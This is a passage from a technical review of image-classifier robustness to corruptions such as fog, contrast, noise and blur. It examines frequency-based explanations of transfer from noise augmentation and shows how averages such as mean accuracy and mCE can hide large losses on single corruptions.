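The results on fog and contrast support the hypothesis. The low-pass filter, without any noise in training, cut accuracy on contrast in CIFAR-10-C from 82.3 to 69.2 per cent. This drop is about half the one from Gaussian augmentation. On ImageNet, the filter lowered accuracy on both corruptions more than noise training did, although it also lowered accuracy more on clean images. A bias towards low frequencies is therefore enough to cause such losses.

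The high-pass filter on ImageNet gives even better support. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 64.6 per cent on fog and from 44.5 to 49.1 per cent on contrast, but fell on clean images and on all ten other corruptions. Gains this large are surprising because the filter removes less than 1 per cent of the frequencies. They may partly be due to the filter discarding overall brightness, which haze changes. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass network lost accuracy on every corruption, though much less on fog and contrast than on noise and blur.

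The hypothesis only partly explains the results on noise. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter raised accuracy on shot noise from 67.7 to 74.5 per cent, whereas Gaussian augmentation raised it to 92.3. On ImageNet, the filter keeps about 4 per cent of the frequencies and so removes about 96 per cent of the energy of white noise. Yet it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise only from 44.9 to 49.0 per cent, compared with 69.6 for Gaussian augmentation. Across the three noise types in each benchmark, the filter achieved between 16 and 27 per cent of the gain from Gaussian augmentation. Most of that gain must come from something else, most likely from the network becoming robust to noise in the frequencies it still uses.

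JPEG compression is another exception. It mainly disturbs fine detail, but the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on it by 9.4 points on ImageNet.

### Blurs that get worse

Blur mainly affects fine detail, yet Gaussian noise augmentation lowered accuracy on motion blur and, slightly, on defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C. The low-pass filter improved accuracy on all five blurs in the same benchmark. A low-frequency bias therefore seems to help with blur, but training on noise is an unreliable way to produce it. The filter works better here because it removes much of the detail that blur would remove, which makes the network's inputs from sharp and blurred pictures more similar. Training on noise leaves that detail in place and adds grain.

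The energy measure squares the size of the change at each frequency, so adding fine detail and removing it count equally. It also doesn't properly account for direction, which matters for motion blur.

Researchers disagree on whether blur is a low-frequency or high-frequency corruption. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Gaussian blur as its low-frequency corruption and Gaussian noise as its high-frequency one, which fits what remains in a blurred image. Yin and colleagues instead classify corruptions by the difference between the corrupted image and the original, so they group blur with noise as high-frequency. Under the first classification, one would expect training on noise to hurt accuracy on blur, and under the second, one would expect it to help. A prediction based on frequency therefore has to specify whether it uses the spectrum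 of the corrupted image or that of the difference.

### Frequency and likeness as predictors

Similarity in a network's features, which Mintun and colleagues measure with the minimal sample distance, gives different predictions from frequency content for some of these cases. The table compares the two. The results are changes in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, except in the last row, which comes from Saikia and colleagues' experiment on 100 ImageNet categories.

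| Training → test | Expected from frequency | Expected from likeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise → glass blur | Gain | Large gain | +24 points |
| Gaussian noise → motion blur | Gain | Little change | −4 points |
| Gaussian noise → fog | Loss | Little change | −18 points |
| Fog noise → fog | Gain | Not measured | −14.5 points |
| Contrast changes → fog | Gain | Gain, since fog lowers contrast | Gain |

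Results on glass blur suggest that transfer depends on how similarly two corruptions affect a network's features, and not only on their frequency content. Noise training closed 60 per cent of the gap to clean accuracy on glass blur, 27 per cent on Gaussian blur and 7 per cent on zoom blur. Frequency content does not predict this difference, because it groups glass blur with the other blurs. However, glass blur affects a network's features in much the same way as noise. Glass blur also had the most room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference.

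The low-pass filter also closed 78 per cent of the gap on glass blur, more than on any other blur, so frequency is clearly a factor. But similarity between the corruptions better explains why noise training helps so much with glass blur and so little with the other blurs.

The results on fog favour the frequency hypothesis over the likeness approach, which can hardly ever predict that training on one corruption will lower accuracy on another. The frequency hypothesis correctly predicts that training on Gaussian noise lowers accuracy on fog, but it gets the direction of the change wrong for training on fog noise. The likeness approach makes no firm prediction in that second case, because nobody has measured the distance from fog noise to fog.

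Mintun and colleagues' benchmark of dissimilar corruptions provides further evidence that frequency affects transfer, and this evidence does not depend on fog or the standard contrast corruption. The benchmark includes brown noise, which has most of its energy at low frequencies, and blue noise sample, which consists of fine specks. On the CIFAR-10 version, Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue noise sample from 42.9 to 9.0 per cent but raised it on brown noise from 27.2 to 30.1 per cent. On the ImageNet version, the network trained on correlated adversarial noise had an error of 35.8 per cent on blue noise sample, against 68.6 for the baseline, and 41.0 per cent on brown noise, against 37.5. That network and the baseline were trained with different settings, so the small increase on brown noise is less certain than the large improvement on blue noise sample.

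Knowing that two corruptions are both "noise" is therefore not enough to predict transfer between them. The results fit the frequency hypothesis, but the gain on the blue noise sample corruption could also come from its similarity to impulse noise. Both explanations could be right, and Mintun and colleagues accept that frequency may affect accuracy independently of similarity.

### Methods that use frequency

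If noise training protects only against high-frequency corruptions, another network could be trained for the low-frequency ones, as Saikia and colleagues did with their pair of experts, described earlier. The table compares that pair with a single ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, and with the averaged predictions of two such networks. The second comparison is fairer because averaging two networks usually helps, however they were trained. Scores are ImageNet-C error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

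| Tested on | One network | Two similar networks | High- and low-frequency experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 54 | 53 | 53 |
| Contrast | 48 | 46 | 35 |
| Frost | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Brightness | 52 | 50 | 47 |
| Gaussian noise | 46 | 43 | 36 |
| Motion blur | 50 | 49 | 56 |
| Zoom blur | 61 | 61 | 66 |

The experts gain a lot on contrast, but their gains on frost and brightness are better evidence of transfer among low-frequency corruptions, because one of the experts was trained on contrast. On fog they do no better than two similar networks. Performance on motion blur and zoom blur gets worse, even though the high-frequency expert was trained on Gaussian blur as well as noise.

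Saikia and colleagues also tested the experts on photographs of road traffic in real fog. When classifying vehicles and other objects cut out from these photographs, the experts had an error of 17.7 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for two similar networks. When the system also had to locate the objects, the experts scored slightly lower in fog, at 24.9 against 25.4. The evidence that the low-frequency expert helps with fog is therefore mixed, and weaker than the experiment on 100 categories suggested.

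Another approach is to cover the whole spectrum in training. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, add a single wave to each colour channel of a training picture:

x′ = clip(x + s · A)

A is a wave with a random frequency and direction, scaled to a fixed size, and s is a random strength that is usually small but occasionally large. The network trains on pictures with these waves added, alongside ordinary ones. Some networks normalise their internal values using averages over each batch. For these networks, Vaish and colleagues keep separate averages for the two kinds of picture, because the waves would otherwise distort the averages for ordinary ones.

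Training ResNet-50 on artificial waves raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 46.2 per cent and its clean accuracy from 75.6 to 76.5 per cent. Accuracy on the dissimilar corruptions of Mintun and colleagues also rose, from 39.9 to 47.6 per cent. Training on the waves can evidently help with many corruptions that look nothing like them.

These averages do not show whether accuracy rose on fog or contrast. Heat maps of ResNet-18 networks trained with both the waves and other augmentation improved mainly at middle and high frequencies. Given the fog-noise experiment, even an improvement at low frequencies may not mean higher accuracy on fog or contrast, since the waves, like fog noise, leave the picture's contrast intact.

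Two studies from 2025 provide clearer evidence on the low-frequency corruptions. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trains a ResNet-18 with a penalty that favours low-frequency features and compares it with a "push-pull" network, which has a modified convolutional layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Tested on | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Low-frequency penalty | Push-pull network |
|---|---|---|---|
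| All corruptions, average | 68.3 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Fog | 70.8 | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| Contrast | 53.8 | 52.6 | 49.7 |

The push-pull network gained about 14 points on noise but lost 6 on fog and 4 on contrast. Gaussian augmentation produces the same pattern, although it changes the training images rather than the network. The losses from the low-frequency penalty are small but in the direction the frequency hypothesis predicts.

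*FastDINOv2* (2025) uses DINOv2, a method that learns features from unlabelled images, but starts training on low-frequency versions of the images before moving to full detail. It reports that a simple classifier trained on the resulting features was more robust than the baseline to low-frequency corruptions as a group (brightness, contrast, fog and frost). Adding patches of Gaussian noise shifted robustness towards high-frequency corruptions. The order in which a network is trained on coarse and fine detail may therefore matter as well as the frequencies in its training images, and comparing spectra would not show the effect of order.

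## How to read an average score over many corruptions

The push-pull network gained 2 points of average accuracy but lost 6 on fog. Someone who saw only the average would call it more robust and might wrongly choose it for use in fog. The two most common averages in this literature are mean accuracy and mean corruption error (mCE), and the same training can improve one while worsening the other.

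### The two formulas

Let E_k(f) be the error of network f on corruption k, in per cent and averaged over the five severities, and let K be the number of corruptions. Then

mean accuracy = 100 − (1/K) · Σ_k E_k(f)

mCE = (100/K) · Σ_k [E_k(f) / E_k(f₀)]

where f₀ is a fixed reference network. The reference network itself always has an mCE of 100, and lower is better.

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's, because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides the subject more than a change of brightness does. For CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues divide by the errors of their own clean-trained Wide ResNet, so an mCE of 98 in their paper means slightly fewer errors relative to clean training. On ImageNet-C, an ordinary clean-trained ResNet-50 already scores about 77 because AlexNet is much weaker, so the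 two scores can't be compared directly.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every picture wrong. With that baseline, every denominator is 100 and mCE equals the mean error. Mean accuracy and mCE are therefore the same kind of score with different baselines, and the choice of baseline matters much more than their remark suggests.

### Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C

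In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Yin and colleagues, the improvement from Gaussian augmentation looks solid in mean accuracy, which rose from 77.3 to 82.9 per cent, but almost absent in mCE, which fell only from 100 to 98.3. The next table splits both changes by corruption, grouped by the size and direction of the effect. All the figures are calculated from the paper's accuracies.

| Corruptions | Change in mean accuracy | Change in mCE |
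|---|---|---|
| Shot, impulse and speckle noise | +5.0 | −14.1 |
| Glass blur, pixelate, JPEG | +3.4 | −11.4 |
| Gaussian blur, snow, zoom blur | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Brightness, defocus blur, elastic, motion blur | −0.6 | +5.7 |
| Fog, contrast | −2.9 | +21.5 |
| All 15 | +5.6 | −1.7 |

The three noise types account for 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained in average accuracy. The average over the other twelve corruptions rises only from 80.6 to 81.4 per cent.

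Error rose from 10.0 to 28.1 per cent on fog (2.8-fold) and from 17.8 to 43.0 per cent on contrast (2.4-fold). These increases lower mean accuracy by 2.9 points but add 21.5 points to mCE, which cancels nearly all the gains on the other thirteen corruptions. Over those thirteen alone, mCE would be about 73.

Over the twelve corruptions that are not noise, mean accuracy is 0.8 points higher than with clean training, but mCE is clearly worse, at 115.

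### The hidden weights

Mean accuracy gives every corruption the same weight. In mCE, the weight depends on how well the reference network does. If the error on corruption k changes by one percentage point, mCE changes by

100 / (K · E_k(f₀))

so a small reference error makes for a large weight. The table gives some of these weights for CIFAR-10-C with the clean-trained reference of Yin and colleagues.

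| Corruption | Error of the reference, per cent | Change in mCE per point of error |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.1 | 1.31 |
| Fog | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 17.8 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 0.21 |
| Glass blur | 43.2 | 0.15 |
| Impulse noise | 45.7 | 0.15 |

In mCE, a point lost on fog counts more than four times as much as a point gained on glass blur. Brightness, the mildest corruption on the list, has the largest weight, about nine times that of impulse noise. Gaussian augmentation lost 2.5 points on brightness, which raised mCE by 3.3 points, while its gain of 24.6 points on shot noise lowered mCE by only 5.1.

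This weighting has some justification. A rise in error from 5 to 10 per cent doubles the number of mistakes, which someone relying on the network would notice, while a rise from 45 to 50 per cent makes a bad network only slightly worse. But the weights depend on which network the researchers chose as the reference, and a reader can't work them out without knowing that network's error on every corruption.

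AlexNet gives much more even weights. Its errors on ImageNet-C range from 56.5 per cent on brightness to 92.3 per cent on impulse noise, so the largest weight is only 1.6 times the smallest, and mCE behaves much like an ordinary mean error. An accurate reference network gives uneven weights because it makes few mistakes on the easy corruptions. Dividing by the errors of a strong modern network would change the meaning of mCE, even with the same images and formula.

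### When the ranking reverses

The next table compares the networks of Yin and colleagues on four measures. The low-pass filter, described earlier, removes fine detail before the picture reaches the network. The last column gives each network's largest loss of accuracy on any one corruption, compared with the clean-trained network.

| Training | Mean accuracy | Non-noise average | mCE | Largest loss, in points |
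|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 77.3 | 80.6 | 100 | – |
| Gaussian augmentation | 82.9 | 81.4 | 98.3 | 25.2 (contrast) |
| Adversarial training | 80.9 | 81.7 | 108.2 | 17.3 (fog) |
| Low-pass filter | 83.0 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 13.1 (contrast) |
| AutoAugment | 86.1 | 87.2 | 63.8 | 2.5 (pixelate) |

Adversarial training gives a mean accuracy almost 4 points higher than clean training, but its mCE is 8 points worse. Brightness alone adds 10 points to mCE, because the error on it rose from 5.1 to 13.0 per cent, and fog adds nearly 12. The higher error on brightness is mostly due to a general loss of accuracy, since the network was also 9 points worse on clean pictures.

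Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass filter are nearly tied on mean accuracy, but the filter leads by 5 points on the non-noise average and by 9 on mCE. AutoAugment ranks first on all four measures, so the choice of score doesn't affect its rank.

A comparison based on an average of ratios can also change with the choice of reference. On the same data, the clean-trained network has an mCE of 120 when the adversarially trained network is the reference, so each of the two scores worse when the other is the reference. For Gaussian augmentation, the comparison changes from a near tie to a large gap. The noise-trained network scores 98 against the clean-trained one, but the clean-trained one scores 168 against it. This happens because a ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, so an arithmetic mean gives more weight to the corruptions on which a network does worse than the reference.

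A geometric mean of the ratios would avoid this, because swapping the two networks would invert the score. It gives 76 for Gaussian augmentation and 93 for adversarial training, so both would count as improvements, but the score would not show how they perform on fog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which measures how much a network deteriorates instead of how many errors it makes. With E₀ for the error on clean pictures, it averages

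[E_k(f) − E₀(f)] / [E_k(f₀) − E₀(f₀)]

over the corruptions. They introduced it because a network can have a lower mCE than another simply by being more accurate on everything. By this measure, they found that many networks later than AlexNet were worse than AlexNet, although their mCE was much better, and concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

On CIFAR-10, with the clean-trained network as the reference, relative mCE is 85 for Gaussian augmentation and 44 for adversarial training. By this measure the adversarially trained network looks far better than the noise-trained one, even though it has the worst mCE in the table. This is because it has less accuracy to lose, scoring 87.3 per cent on clean pictures against 93.7 for the noise-trained network. Relative mCE is useful for studying what a corruption does to a network, but it is a risky basis for choosing one. Doing badly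 on clean pictures can improve a network's relative mCE, so the measure should always be reported with clean accuracy.

On ImageNet-C, leaving out the noise corruptions can reverse which of two networks has the higher average accuracy. Rusak and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise of five strengths with AugMix. The noise-trained network had a mean accuracy of 49.2 per cent across all corruptions, against 48.3 for AugMix, but without the noise types it averaged 45.2 against 50.4. Both had an mCE of 65. The noise-trained network is the better choice for someone who expects grainy pictures, and AugMix is better for almost anyone else.

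### How the list of corruptions affects the score

Three of the fifteen corruption types in ImageNet-C are noise. A method that gains 30 points on each of them and nothing on the other twelve raises the mean by 3 × 30/15 = 6 points. Roughly this happened when Rusak and colleagues trained on noise, where the noise types account for about 6.3 of the 10.2 points gained in the mean.

The choice of corruptions can also turn a gain into a loss. If CIFAR-10-C consisted only of the three weather types that Yin and colleagues tested (snow, fog and brightness), Gaussian augmentation would lower mean accuracy from 90.0 to 84.2 per cent. With only their five blurs, it would raise mean accuracy from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent. Either list could be reasonable for a particular use, such as a roadside camera or a hand-held one, respectively.

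Because every type has equal weight, a kind of damage also counts for more if the benchmark splits it into several types. The noises, the blurs, pixelate and JPEG, which overlap in the scores of Laugros and colleagues, are nine of the fifteen types and so make up 60 per cent of the mean. A method that helps with damaged texture will therefore do well on ImageNet-C largely regardless of how it affects accuracy on fog.

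A few corruptions can also determine a method's average lead on the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues assembled. On the ImageNet version, the small leads of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian over the baseline come from two corruptions, blue noise sample and checkerboard. Without these two, the error is 57.3 per cent for AutoAugment, 57.2 for Patch Gaussian and 57.4 for the baseline. AugMix keeps part of its lead, with an error of 54.3 per cent.

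Even the strongest method on that set, DeepAugment combined with AugMix, gets about 85 per cent of its total gain over the ten corruptions from three of them. It cuts the error by 34 points on blue noise sample, 31 on single-frequency noise and 15 on concentric waves. On sparkles and checkerboard it does slightly worse than the baseline. Mintun and colleagues conclude that a single benchmark and an aggregate score are probably not enough to judge robustness to unknown corruptions.

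The average is also less certain than it looks because the list has so few types. A benchmark with 15 types at five severities has 75 test conditions, but the scores at the five severities of one type rise and fall together. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), which relates changes inside a network to its errors on corrupted pictures, therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole corruption types, keeping all five severities of each type together.

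The same reasoning applies to Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C. Across the fifteen corruption types, the changes in accuracy range from −25 to +29 points, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the fifteen types were a random sample of all the corruptions a network might meet, the average gain of 5.6 points would have a standard error of 16/√15, or about 4 points. The types aren't a random sample, and several are similar to one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. I have little confidence that this network would be more accurate than the clean-trained one on a sixteenth corruption chosen at random.

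### The case for a single score

An average score is useful because someone has to choose a network before knowing which corruptions it will face, and a table of fifteen gains and losses doesn't rank the options. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the world, and an average is the natural estimate of an expectation. They also wanted a fixed set of tests to stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking favourable results. A researcher who can choose which corruptions to discuss can make almost any method look good, and a fixed average removes that choice.

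This defence works as far as the weights are right. Mean accuracy is the expected accuracy of a user for whom all fifteen types and all five severities are equally common and clean pictures never occur. Few cameras produce such a mixture. Gaussian augmentation cost Yin and colleagues 2.6 points on clean pictures and gained 5.6 on the average corrupted one, so it pays only if more than about 31 per cent of the pictures are corrupted:

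5.6 · p > 2.6 · (1 − p), which gives p > 0.31

where p is the share of corrupted pictures. The kind of corruption matters as well. For a camera whose pictures suffer from either shot noise or fog, with a gain of 24.6 points on one and a loss of 18.0 on the other, noise training stops paying once fog makes up more than about 58 per cent of the bad pictures.

A user who knows these shares can calculate the right average from the accuracy on each corruption, but not from the published mean. This is a stronger reason to publish the separate scores than to drop the mean.

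### What to report beside the average

The change on each corruption is the most useful addition to an average score, because a reader can calculate every other summary from it. It takes one row of fifteen numbers per network. Yin and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues both print such rows, and the arithmetic above required them.

Where space is short, reporting the largest loss alongside the mean does the most to prevent misunderstanding. "Mean accuracy up 5.6 points, contrast down 25.2" fairly summarizes Gaussian augmentation. The same problem arises in other fields. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) notes that a method can lower the average error and still leave one severe failure, so average and worst-case measures conflict. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models that combine video, sound and text, reports accuracy on the worst variant of each corruption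 next to the mean, to show how much lucky variants raise the mean.

For networks trained on noise, the average over non-noise corruptions measures transfer without counting gains from training on noise similar to the test noise. Rusak and colleagues put brackets around scores on corruptions seen in training, which is also worth copying but requires some judgement. They leave the brackets off for correlated adversarial noise, arguing that it differs enough from the benchmark's noise. Yet the network trained on it scores 64 or 65 per cent on all three noise types, which account for about two thirds of its overall gain. The network trained on uncorrelated adversarial noise scores about the same on those types, and its score is in brackets. Marking only corruptions that share a name with the training corruption would also miss the problem in CIFAR-10-C as Yin and colleagues use it, because their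 list leaves out Gaussian noise but keeps three other kinds of noise.

Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, give one robustness figure per image set, the mean over 19 corruptions. On CIFAR-10, training with Gaussian noise raised this mean from 73.0 to 83.3 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 93.9 to 91.7 per cent. Their noise is very similar to that of Yin and colleagues, with a strength of up to 0.1 on every picture, so accuracy on fog and contrast may well have dropped here too, which the mean can't show. The standard deviation they report, 0.4 points over five training runs, can't show it either, because it measures how much the mean varies between runs and not how much the effect varies between corruptions.

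*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group, is more informative because it reports averages over both the 15 standard types and the dissimilar set of Mintun and colleagues. It also excludes from training any noise type that the test sets contain. Adding noise to random erasing, which covers part of each training picture, raised accuracy by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, from 72.9 to 85.0 per cent, but by only 3.0 points on the dissimilar set. A reader who saw only the first gain would expect far too much of the method on unfamiliar corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet, both gains were only 1.2 points.

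Papers from 2026 often use a single accuracy figure when robustness is one result among several. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C to compare ways of measuring similarity inside a network. One version raises a ResNet-18's ImageNet-C accuracy from 32.9 to 36.8 per cent but lowers its accuracy on clean pictures by 1.8 points. The paper's preferred version gains 1.9 points on ImageNet-C and loses 0.6 on clean pictures. Reporting clean accuracy too shows that trade-off, but not any trade-off between corruptions. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses plain accuracy on ImageNet-C, to compare optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training.

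Even within one paper, "corruption accuracy" can refer to different sets of corruptions. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) uses four types for CIFAR-10 in its standard experiments (Gaussian noise, shot noise, brightness and contrast) and all fifteen in its larger ones. For CIFAR-100 it uses only Gaussian noise. The paper states this openly, which matters because the choice of corruptions can change the result. In the results of Yin and colleagues, Gaussian augmentation lowers mean accuracy on shot noise, brightness and contrast from 81.6 to 80.6 per cent. Adding Gaussian noise to that average would almost certainly turn the loss into a gain.

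*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count the people in a picture, reports three summaries: the mean error on corrupted pictures, the percentage by which it exceeds the error on clean ones, and an mCE with a named reference model for each data set. With these, a reader can distinguish a program that is accurate on clean pictures from one whose error rises little under corruption. All three average over 23 corruptions, so a reader could still miss that a program fails badly on one of them.
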